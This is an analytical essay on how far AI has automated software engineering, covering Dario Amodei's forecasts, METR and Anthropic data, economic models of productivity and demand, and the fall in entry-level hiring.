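METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. But models had improved at this task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had too few judgement tasks to say how fast models were getting better at them.

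Anthropic has tried to measure the wider work directly. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

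The share had been under 1% in February, when Amodei spoke to Kamath. More than 90% of the work now involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but none of it was fully autonomous. The estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, and the work is AI research rather than ordinary software engineering. Even so, it gives the best comparison available within one company. Claude wrote at least 90% of the new code around the time it led about a quarter of the research and development. The two shares measure different things, so the gap between them is not exact, but it is large enough to suggest that coding came first at Anthropic.

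OpenAI's results are less clear-cut. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A follow-up report in November found that agents finished 46% of the real tasks delegated to them that would have taken a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

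Udinmwen's breakdown suggests that some coding will be automated later than some of the work around it, which complicates the claim that coding comes first. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model while it trains. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the systems that run a finished model. Those systems have to be fast and reliable for a huge number of users, so they are probably among the hardest software to write.

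Real work also seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. By his figures, the real horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the extrapolated ones were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He acknowledges several objections, including that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead. Staff may also keep the easy tasks for quick requests and delegate the ones they are stuck on. These objections might shrink the gap considerably, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a more than 30-fold difference.

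### Whether the code is good enough to keep

Passing tests is a low standard for code that a team will have to maintain. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives AI models real problems from public software projects and runs tests to check their solutions. Maintainers of such projects rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to the quality of the code and its failure to follow the projects' conventions.

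This is what one would expect from the training method, which gives a clear program and a muddled one the same reward if both pass the tests. A maintainer cares about the difference because somebody will have to change the program later. When reviewing it, the maintainer is in effect guessing how hard that will be, which is slow feedback that training leaves out.

The result may understate or overstate how well AI writes software. It dates from April 2026 at the latest, and models have improved a great deal since then. Maintainers also send back plenty of work by people, often for small things the programmer can fix in an hour. On the other hand, a maintainer's approval doesn't show that a change will last. Coding agents have been writing whole programs for only a year or two, so no AI-written program is ten years old yet, and the question raised by Naur's compiler is still open.

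### Amodei's dated forecasts

Amodei gave dates for his forecasts twice before he spoke to Kamath. In March 2025, as Fore reported, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in a year "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. In January 2026 he said that "we might be 6 to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end.

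| Forecast | Latest date | Outcome at Anthropic | Outcome elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Over 80% in June 2026 and over 90% in September 2026 | Some start-ups passed it, but large companies reported much lower shares |
| AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | True of Claude Code, but not of the whole company | True of some start-ups |
| AI might do most or all of engineers' work end to end | January 2027 | Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, with none fully autonomous | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours |

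The 90% forecast was right about the direction but set too early a date, even for Anthropic. Amodei judged it more favorably, telling Patel in February 2026 that the company had already reached 90%. That is hard to reconcile with the company's figure of more than 80% four months later, though he may have been counting lines of code or thinking of particular teams. He also remembered the forecast as eight or nine months old when it was eleven, which makes the delay look shorter.

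For the industry as a whole, the forecast failed. Willison dates the turning point to November 2025, two months after Amodei's deadline, when new models from OpenAI and Anthropic began to do what he asked almost every time. He says the code from earlier models mostly worked but needed close attention. Companies then needed time to change their habits. Amodei had forecast what AI would actually be writing, so slow adoption counts against him as much as weak models do.

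Amodei's critics were no more accurate. Fore also quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who thought AI might write 20–30% of code, "not 90%". That estimate was far too low for the companies that adopted AI fastest.

The January forecast has about six weeks left. It will almost certainly fail if it means *all* of the work, since Anthropic itself found nothing fully autonomous in August. "Most" is harder to rule out, because the share of work Claude led was rising quickly and may now be well above 26% with Anthropic's best models. But going from a quarter of the work at one AI company to most of the work of software engineers in general by late January would be extraordinary. Some of the ridicule of Amodei is still unfair. A widely shared post that Windows Central reproduced dropped his "most, maybe" and said he had predicted that models would do all of it.

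Both forecasts were hedged with words such as "may" and "might", which makes them hard to refute and easy to misreport. A reader who wants to use Amodei's dates could reasonably accept the direction of change he predicts but add at least a year, or longer for an old company with old software. Two forecasts are too few to justify a more precise correction.

### A faster timetable and a calmer one

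Cherny expects the profession to change sooner than Amodei's answer to Kamath implied. In February he predicted that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of 2026, and that "builder" would replace it. According to Munis, Cherny also expected many other companies to have Claude write all their code by then. He thought engineers still needed to understand the underlying principles, but said that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter".

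Cherny reasons from his own team, where the designer, the product manager and a manager who hadn't programmed for 15 years all produce code. If everyone can code, coding no longer distinguishes engineers. But he told Newton that there might be 100 times as many people writing code, or using agents to write it, as there are today. He also acknowledged that change could take time, citing tractors, which took about 70 years to outnumber horses on American farms.

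A small team with a new product and free access to the latest models has close to the best conditions for meeting this timetable. Cherny's working habits are also more cautious than his predictions. As of February, he had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked the code because many people ran the program and someone had to make sure it was safe.

Booch sees much less of a break with the past. He compares coding agents to compilers, which also frightened programmers when they first appeared, and treats AI as one more rise in abstraction. Each rise lets people describe what they want more broadly and leave more detail to the machine. He tells developers that "your tools are changing, but your problems are not", and he expects more demand for engineers who can manage large systems and the people around them.

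History partly supports Booch, since programmers did survive compilers. But agents also make the design choices that a vague request leaves open, so AI can take on work that earlier tools left to people. His argument that AI handles only familiar patterns also looks weaker after a year in which METR's horizons grew so quickly, although the failures on OpenAI's inference code suggest that he was right about some specialised work. Booch does expect agents to take over much of the delivery pipeline, the systems that test new code and release it to users, and says that the people who run it will have to retrain.

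### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei's company sells coding tools, so he has a commercial interest in forecasting that AI will soon do engineers' work. An executive who believes the forecast may buy Claude Code sooner, or buy more of it. Both forecasts to which he attached dates were too early. That commercial interest could explain the error, but he could also have overestimated how quickly other companies move because he spends his days with the newest models.

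Amodei's interest in his claim is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on him. METR's time horizons and the maintainers' reviews together are evidence of fast progress in coding and slower progress in the rest of software engineering. The doubters have interests too. Booch and Krishna work for IBM, which sells software and the services of people who build it, so it has a strong reason to tell customers they will keep needing both.

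Anthropic has been only partly open with its evidence. It let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take the most important evidence on trust.

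Anthropic's actions are easier to judge than Amodei's motives. The company relies on Claude to write most of its own code, including the product it sells, and would suffer quickly if the code were bad, which is good evidence that it believes what he says about coding. Yet Cherny told Newton that his team was short of good engineers and was hiring them as fast as it could, which suggests that Anthropic still needs people for the engineering even after handing over the coding.

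## What the remaining five per cent is worth

Anthropic was still short of engineers in 2026, even though Claude wrote more than 90% of its new code. Amodei gives a reason why people might stay useful even when they do only 5% of a task. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that the 5% "gets super amplified and levered", making the person "20 times more productive", and he calls this comparative advantage.

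For the argument to reassure a young engineer, four things have to be true:

- AI removes 95% of the time the task takes, which is different from writing 95% of the code.
- The engineer spends little extra time instructing the AI and checking its work.
- Customers want far more software once it is cheaper to make.
- The engineer keeps some of the gain as pay, because few others can do the remaining 5%.

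Amodei discussed none of these conditions in his answer, and some of them are much shakier than others.

### From 95% to 20 times

If AI does a share *a* of an engineer's task, Brooks's formula applies again, and the engineer can finish 1/(1 − *a*) such tasks in the time that one used to take. That is 2 tasks at 50%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

Small errors in *a* matter a lot near 95%. A share of 94% gives about 17, and 96% gives 25. Because *a* is a share of total working time, an engineer who codes for a third of the week and hands 95% of the coding to AI becomes only about 1.5 times as productive.

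The engineer also has to read what the AI produces. Let *c* be the time spent checking, as a fraction of the time the AI's share used to take. The multiplier becomes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *c* × *a*).

If checking work takes a tenth of the time it used to take to do it, the engineer in the example spends 5 hours on the remaining work and 9.5 hours checking the rest. The task takes 14.5 hours instead of 100, so the multiplier is about 6.9.

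| Share done by AI | No checking | Checking takes a tenth of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. When part of a process speeds up, the part that didn't speed up limits the total gain. Amodei had explained the law to Kamath earlier in the conversation, but he applied it to companies, saying that once software is easy to write, a company's other advantages matter more. He didn't apply it to his own 5%, where it cuts the gain by about two-thirds.

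As long as checking takes a tenth of the old time, the multiplier cannot go above 10, however much of the task AI does. Any further gain has to come from faster checking. Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, now has Claude look for faults in every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested this on old changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is impressive, since the engineers had missed all of them, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

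### When one bad step spoils the rest

Amdahl's law treats a job as a set of separate blocks of time, but economists have also studied jobs whose steps depend on one another. The best-known model is Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains that in this model, the failure of any one step makes the entire process fail.

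In a simple version, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is all the qualities multiplied together. Adding refunds to the clothes shop took nine steps. Suppose AI does eight of them and a person does the ninth. If each of the AI's steps has a quality of 0.9, the eight multiply to 0.43, and a person who improves the ninth step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.04 to the value of the product. If the AI's steps improve to 0.99, the eight multiply to 0.92, and the same improvement by the person adds about 0.09, about twice as much as before.

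This supports Amodei's conclusion, but for a different reason. In Amodei's account, engineers become valuable because they finish more tasks, whereas in Kremer's model workers become valuable because a mistake would ruin more of the work.

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied the O-ring model to automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) summarises their finding that automation is "lumpy", arriving in jumps, because people move their time from one task to another. If AI takes over one step, the person can spend the hours saved on the remaining steps and do them better. To take over the next step, AI has to beat someone who is now more careful. An employer may therefore see little point in automating one more step, and later find it worthwhile to automate several at once. An engineer in such a job could become more valuable for years and then suddenly lose most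 of the work.

*Chaining Tasks* adds that the order of the steps matters as well as the share that AI can do, because AI saves the most time when it can do neighbouring steps in one run. Suppose AI does 95 of the original 100 hours of work, and each handover between the AI and the engineer takes the engineer an hour. If the AI does its share in a single block, with one handover, the engineer spends 6 hours and the multiplier is about 17. If the engineer's 5 hours are scattered through the task and require ten handovers, the engineer spends 15 hours and the multiplier falls to 6.7.

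Some models of the whole economy rest on the same idea. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on economic growth, tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from those it can. It uses one fixed number for how much tasks depend on each other, though its developers say the real pattern is probably much more complex and changes over time.

### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough test of this. From July to September 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the stock market filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company had reported a figure of eight times for the previous quarter, and warned then that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

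Even the share of code that Claude writes depends on which code is counted. Anthropic says its figure of more than 80% in May covered only code that had gone into its products and systems, while its leaders' figure of 90% or more included scripts and experiments. The broader count probably explains why Amodei told Patel in February that the company had already reached 90%.

Amodei's estimates of the overall gain are far smaller than the growth in code. In June he told Emily Chang on Bloomberg's *The Circuit* that AI was raising total factor productivity by 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year earlier. These figures appear in the summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs, including labour and computing power. A Chinese write-up of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026), says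 that he meant research and development and that the gain was still growing exponentially.

His estimates are loose, and are probably impressions rather than measurements. In February he had told Patel that coding models gave a speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. But if the gain was already 10–15% in June 2025, it was probably not just 5% that August. The direction is still the same in both interviews.

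The amount of code written can rise a lot while overall productivity rises only a little. Suppose coding was 23% of the work of developing a new model, and nothing else sped up. Making the coding eight times faster would raise overall productivity by 25%, in the middle of Amodei's range. Making it 45 times faster would raise it by only 29%. Most of the benefit comes from the first eightfold speedup because the other 77% of the work still takes as long as before. The 23% is only an illustration, since Anthropic hasn't published the real share.

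METR's October estimate was that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as before. Research speed is a different measure from total factor productivity, but in the example above, faster coding alone could hardly have produced such a gain. If METR is right, AI had begun to speed up the other work too.

Anthropic's staff give a higher figure than Amodei does. In March the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In February, Patel had raised the problem of self-reported productivity with Amodei, citing a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every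 few months when it released a new model. The study tested much weaker tools, so it is weak evidence of how productive developers are today, but it is still a good reason not to rely on how productive people feel.

Some of the extra code also does work people would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had evidently not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Because people tend to do the most valuable work first, an engineer who produces 20 times as much is likely to produce less than 20 times the value.

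### How many engineers

If engineers become 20 times as productive and customers want no more software than before, employers need only one engineer in 20. The other jobs survive only if people buy a lot more software when it becomes cheaper.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 0.5%. Suppose *e* stays constant and the price of software falls in proportion to the labour needed to make it. A fall in price to a twentieth then multiplies purchases by 20ᵉ. Each piece of software needs a twentieth of the labour, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of 20ᵉ / 20, or 20^(*e* − 1).

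| Elasticity *e* | Engineers needed if each is 20 times as productive | If each is 6.9 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 times as many | 0.38 times as many |
| 1 | The same number | The same number |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times as many | 2.6 times as many |

A profession of 100,000 people could therefore shrink to 22,000 or grow to 450,000 with the same AI. Higher productivity makes the change larger but doesn't determine its direction.

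The last stage of Amodei's scale was a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. With a multiplier of 20, that would require *e* to be about 0.23, so customers would hardly respond to software costing a twentieth as much. With a multiplier of 6.9, the number of engineers could not fall by more than about 86%, even if customers bought no extra software. A 90% fall therefore probably requires either that AI also take over most of the checking or that a large part of the price of software stay the same.

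The assumption about prices is the weakest part of the calculation. The price of software also has to cover sales staff, profits and now the cost of running AI. Suppose engineers' labour is only half of the price, and the other half doesn't change. A 20-fold rise in productivity then lowers the price by 47.5%, not 95%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the case that looked best for engineers, customers buy about 2.6 times as much software, but employers need 87% fewer engineers.

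Nobody knows what *e* will be over such a large change in price. According to Anthropic, programmers and their agents saved about a billion code changes on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for roughly 14 billion a year. People clearly make much more software when it takes less effort, but these counts don't measure how much anyone would pay for it. In February Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was, since he saw people starting many projects but not the new products he would have expected.

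Amodei guessed in his June interview that the software industry would grow, although some companies would lose badly. In the simple calculation, total spending on software changes by the same factor as the number of engineers, so a larger industry would need more of them. Yet he had told Patel that he expected demand for engineers to fall by 90%. Both forecasts can be right only if a much larger share of spending goes to things other than engineers' wages. Some of that money would presumably go to companies that sell AI, including his own.

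In an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei wrote that companies can choose to use AI either to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the same number. He hoped to steer Anthropic's customers towards doing more, but said that the market would inevitably produce both and that this steering might only "buy us some time".

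### What comparative advantage adds

Amodei used the term "comparative advantage" for the leverage a person gets from doing the part of a task that AI can't do. The term has a different meaning in economics. The British economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on how much of one product each country gives up to make another.

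Suppose AI is better than an engineer at both designing and coding features for the clothes shop:

| | Features coded in an hour | Features designed in an hour | Coding given up for each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 features |
| Engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 feature |

Each finished feature needs one design and one piece of code, and the shop can get only 11 hours of AI time a week. Working alone, the AI spends 1 hour coding and 10 hours designing, and finishes 100 features.

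Now the shop hires the engineer for 11 hours. If the engineer designs, the AI can spend slightly more of its time coding, and together they finish 110 features, compared with 101 if the engineer codes. The engineer should design, despite being ten times slower at it than the AI, because the AI could write so much code in each hour it would otherwise spend designing.

The engineer is useful here only because AI time is scarce. If the shop could buy all the AI time it wanted for almost nothing, it would have no reason to hire a person to save some. In 2026 AI was still scarce enough for people to ration it. Chang told Amodei that she had refused to let her son use her Claude account because she needed the tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use. But Amodei said that Anthropic was planning for its computing power to grow tenfold a year, and demand may or may not grow fast enough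 to keep AI scarce.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage either. The shop could also get from 100 features to 110 by buying another 1.1 hours of AI time, so it won't pay the engineer more for 11 hours of work than that AI time would cost. This limits the engineer's hourly wage to a tenth of the AI's hourly price. If AI time costs $200 an hour, the engineer can earn up to $20 an hour. If the price falls to $20, the engineer can earn at most $2 and would do better to find other work. Ricardo's argument shows that the engineer always has something useful to do while AI is scarce, but the pay may be too low to live on.

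In Amodei's version the engineer does something that AI cannot do, so the price of AI time sets no such limit. The engineer's pay depends on how many other people could do the same 5%. *Chaining Tasks* points out that AI can change the skills a job requires by removing its skilled parts. Few people can do the remaining 5% well if it is deciding how refunds should work across a complicated system, but if it is pressing a button to approve the AI's work, almost anyone can, and the 20-fold gain will mostly go to employers or customers.

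The economist Anton Korinek made a similar point about the whole economy on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Workers now receive about two-thirds of total income, and owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, receive the rest. He expects the workers' share to shrink as AI replaces more labour. Wages might not fall, because the economy could grow fast enough to make up for the smaller share, but workers can't count on benefiting from that growth.

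### Why 99% is harder

Amodei called going from 95% to 99% harder, although by the simple formula it should benefit the engineer greatly, raising productivity from 20 times to 100 times. He had good reasons for calling it harder but didn't give them to Kamath.

If AI does 99% of the work, customers would have to want 100 times as much software to keep every engineer busy. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the number of engineers falls to 22% of the original when AI does 95% of the work, and to 10% when it does 99%, which is the 90% fall Amodei described to Patel.

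Checking also takes up more of the engineer's time as AI does more of the work. When AI does 99% of the 100-hour task, the engineer does 1 hour of original work and 9.9 hours of checking, so checking takes about nine-tenths of the engineer's time. Productivity is only a third higher than when AI does 95%.

Employers also have more reason to remove the person. An agent that finishes its part in an hour may have to wait until the next morning for an engineer to do the last 1%, and the employer might accept slightly worse work to avoid the delay. The O-ring model suggests that removing the engineer would be a mistake if AI is bad at the last step, because a bad last step can ruin all the others. So the engineer's role in the last 1% is secure only while AI is much worse at it than people are.

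Amodei was more explicit in June, when he told Chang that if AI automates 90% of a job, people become 10 times more productive at the other 10%, but that "eventually it gets close to 100%" and they have to find something else to do. He said Anthropic was beginning to see this with some engineers, whose productivity AI might no longer be increasing because it was better to let the AI do the work alone. The company also had growing demand for engineers who split their time between technical work and talking to customers, but he admitted that not every software engineer would fit such a role.

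Once 100% of the task is automated, the engineer has no part of it left to amplify, and only Ricardo's argument still applies. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) mathematically models how automation spreads and where this could lead. In the model, the economy moves ever closer to full automation, and production comes to depend entirely on capital.

For someone aged 20 or 25, much depends on how long AI's share of a task stays between 95% and 99%. Amodei told Kamath there was "surprisingly much in that zone" but didn't say how many years it would last. If the human share halved every year, it would fall from 5% to 1% in a little over two years, but Kamath had asked about success over the next ten.

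## What has happened to entry-level software jobs

Amodei's argument about the remaining 5% depends on the young person already having an engineering job. In the United States, where the data are best, such jobs have become harder to get since 2022. Employers there have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI can do, though they haven't dismissed experienced staff in large numbers. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI.

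### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

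From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). That shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept growing.

Older workers have fared better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25, but only about 5 points at ages 26 to 30, which is small enough to be due to chance. A 20-year-old student therefore has more reason to worry than the 25-year-old Kamath asked about, at least if the 25-year-old already has a few years of experience.

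The fall came from less hiring rather than more departures. Suppose a company has 100 junior engineers, and 30% of its juniors leave or are promoted each year. It must hire 30 a year to keep 100. If it hires only 15, it will have 85 juniors after one year, about 75 after two, and eventually 50, without dismissing anyone. Young people who are hired don't seem to earn less, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay.

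The study also used Anthropic's data on Claude usage to distinguish jobs in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from jobs in which they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in jobs where AI replaced tasks, but employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly assisted workers, especially for experienced staff. This fits Amodei's picture of people who stay productive by doing the part that AI can't, but so far most people in that position are not beginners.

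### Fewer ways in, but no rise in unemployment

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, studied the question using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, and a measure they called observed exposure. The measure counts a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work. Automated tasks get full weight, and tasks that AI only assists with get half.

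Computer programmers ranked highest, with 75% of their work covered. Coverage was only 33% for computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, although AI could in theory have sped up 94% of the tasks. One would expect this difference between programmers and the wider group if AI took over coding first.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure. Since ChatGPT appeared, unemployment among the exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the others, but by too little to distinguish from zero. Their test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a rise from 3% to 6% but not a small increase limited to beginners.

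They found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, while their entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes badly, so it would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the ADP payroll records, which come from employers, show the same pattern at the same ages.

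Hiring can slow without changing an occupation's unemployment rate. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Others who might have wanted to be engineers go back to university, stay in a job they had hoped to leave, or take different work, and they wouldn't show up in the comparison either.

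McCrory returned to the subject in a July essay drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's research. He found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar "bloodbath"* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and workers in highly exposed jobs had fared no worse than others. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

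Amodei, who heads McCrory's employer, had predicted something much worse. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed yet, but unemployment figures up to mid-2026 show no sign of such a rise beginning. The hiring figures are closer to what he described, though a 19% shortfall in exposed jobs is far from the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

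In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. As Anthropic customers, these companies probably use AI more than most employers do.

### Programmers and developers

Official US statistics count programmers separately from developers, which allows a rough test of Amodei's distinction. If AI takes over coding first, the number of programmers should fall, while the number of developers should fall less or not at all.

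In its 2025 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of programmers to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, and combined employment of developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 15%. Applied to the Bureau's 2024 counts, these rates would mean about 7,000 fewer programmers and 250,000 more developers. Students have reason not to rely too heavily on these projections, because, as Massenkoff and McCrory point out, the government's forecasts have done little better than extending past trends.

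More recent numbers are less encouraging and less precise. Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* gives an official count of 2.37 million Americans in software development and computer design in May 2026, about 4% below a peak of 2.48 million. The count shows that overall employment in the field had stopped growing, at least for a time, but it can't show whether coding jobs declined first because it combines the kinds of work that Amodei's forecast separates.

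Age seems to matter more than job title. Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* cites the first version of the Stanford study, which found that the number of software *developers* aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% from October 2022 to July 2025. Their broader title didn't protect them. Many junior developers probably work mostly on well-defined coding tasks that someone else has designed. If so, AI is separating coding from engineering as Amodei said it would, but the split is between junior and senior developers rather than between job titles.

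The biggest employers have cut entry-level hiring the most. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) quotes a report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019. Their demand for experienced engineers has held up.

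### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In October 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own workforce, which show more directly how AI changes hiring. Anthropic's economists argue in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy because it has organised its work around AI so thoroughly. They had access to material outsiders rarely see, including personnel records, data on what AI agents did, calendars, internal messages and the scorecards managers fill in after job interviews (Dominguez, *The Agent Workforce Kit*, 2026). They also interviewed 17 employees.

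Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, adds that ads for junior posts fell especially sharply after December 2025. In January, managers in the main technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams had made hiring them a lower priority.

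The drop in Anthropic's advertisements for juniors fits the timing of the technology well. It came a month after November 2025, when Willison put the turning point for coding agents. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that junior numbers also grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. The comparison is useful because all these roles are at the same company, with the same finances and investors.

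Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than it did, even though their share has fallen. The company roughly tripled in size in a year, and it was hiring more technical staff than before. If it grew from about 1,170 people to 3,500 while technical staff went from 61% to 56% of the total, it would have had about 150 junior technical employees at the start and 275 at the end. This is a rough estimate, because the dates of the percentages don't match exactly. An applicant's chance of being hired has changed, however. A company that isn't growing, and that cut the junior share of its hires by the same two-thirds, would hire a third as many juniors.

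The managers' own explanations are more mixed than the headline figures. In April, around a third of managers of machine learning teams and a fifth of managers of software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI. A majority said AI had led them to look for different skills.

### Attention and judgment

Those skills follow from the staff's daily work now. By August, the agents that employees directed were running for six hours for every hour a person worked. This ratio somewhat overstates how much the agents worked. Token Runner explains that the count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, which implies that shorter waits count as work, and that it assumes a 40-hour week for employees. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. If the same percentage applied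 to the counted hours, the agents would have been busy for only 1.2 hours per human hour.

Either way, people can't keep up with what the agents produce. The engineer Lorin Hochstein works through the study's figures in his blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026). At 250 words a minute, someone in marketing would need 12 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours, far more than the 168 hours in a week. So the engineers have to choose what to look at and depend on agents to check the rest.

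Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Employees respond with what the researchers call meta-work: writing instructions for agents, building tools to monitor them, and setting one agent to review another. Meta-work made up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with a trivial problem as urgently as with a serious one. Someone has to judge which problems are serious, and a person who has seen many systems fail is more likely to judge correctly.

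Hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment, and less to specialised technical knowledge or implementation skill. Hochstein thinks this explains the fall in junior hiring better than any lack of expertise among juniors does. Juniors traditionally carry out well-defined tasks. Anthropic's managers seem to believe agents can do those tasks, but don't yet trust them with the decisions a senior engineer makes alone.

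This is good evidence for the order of events in Amodei's forecast and also supports his view that managing AI models would remain useful work. But he described that work to Kamath as something young people might do, while at his own company it has gone mainly to experienced people.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude now does much of that team's work. Clark expects the same change to hit the wider economy hard.

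His argument applies Amodei's point about the 5% to employers. If AI multiplies whatever a person contributes, a company gains more by hiring someone who already contributes a lot. The argument is discouraging for a 22-year-old because intuition takes time to acquire. The managers' stated preference is slightly more hopeful, because judgment and autonomy are not the same as years of experience. A young applicant who has built and run a product that people use can show some of both, though few 22-year-old applicants have had the chance.

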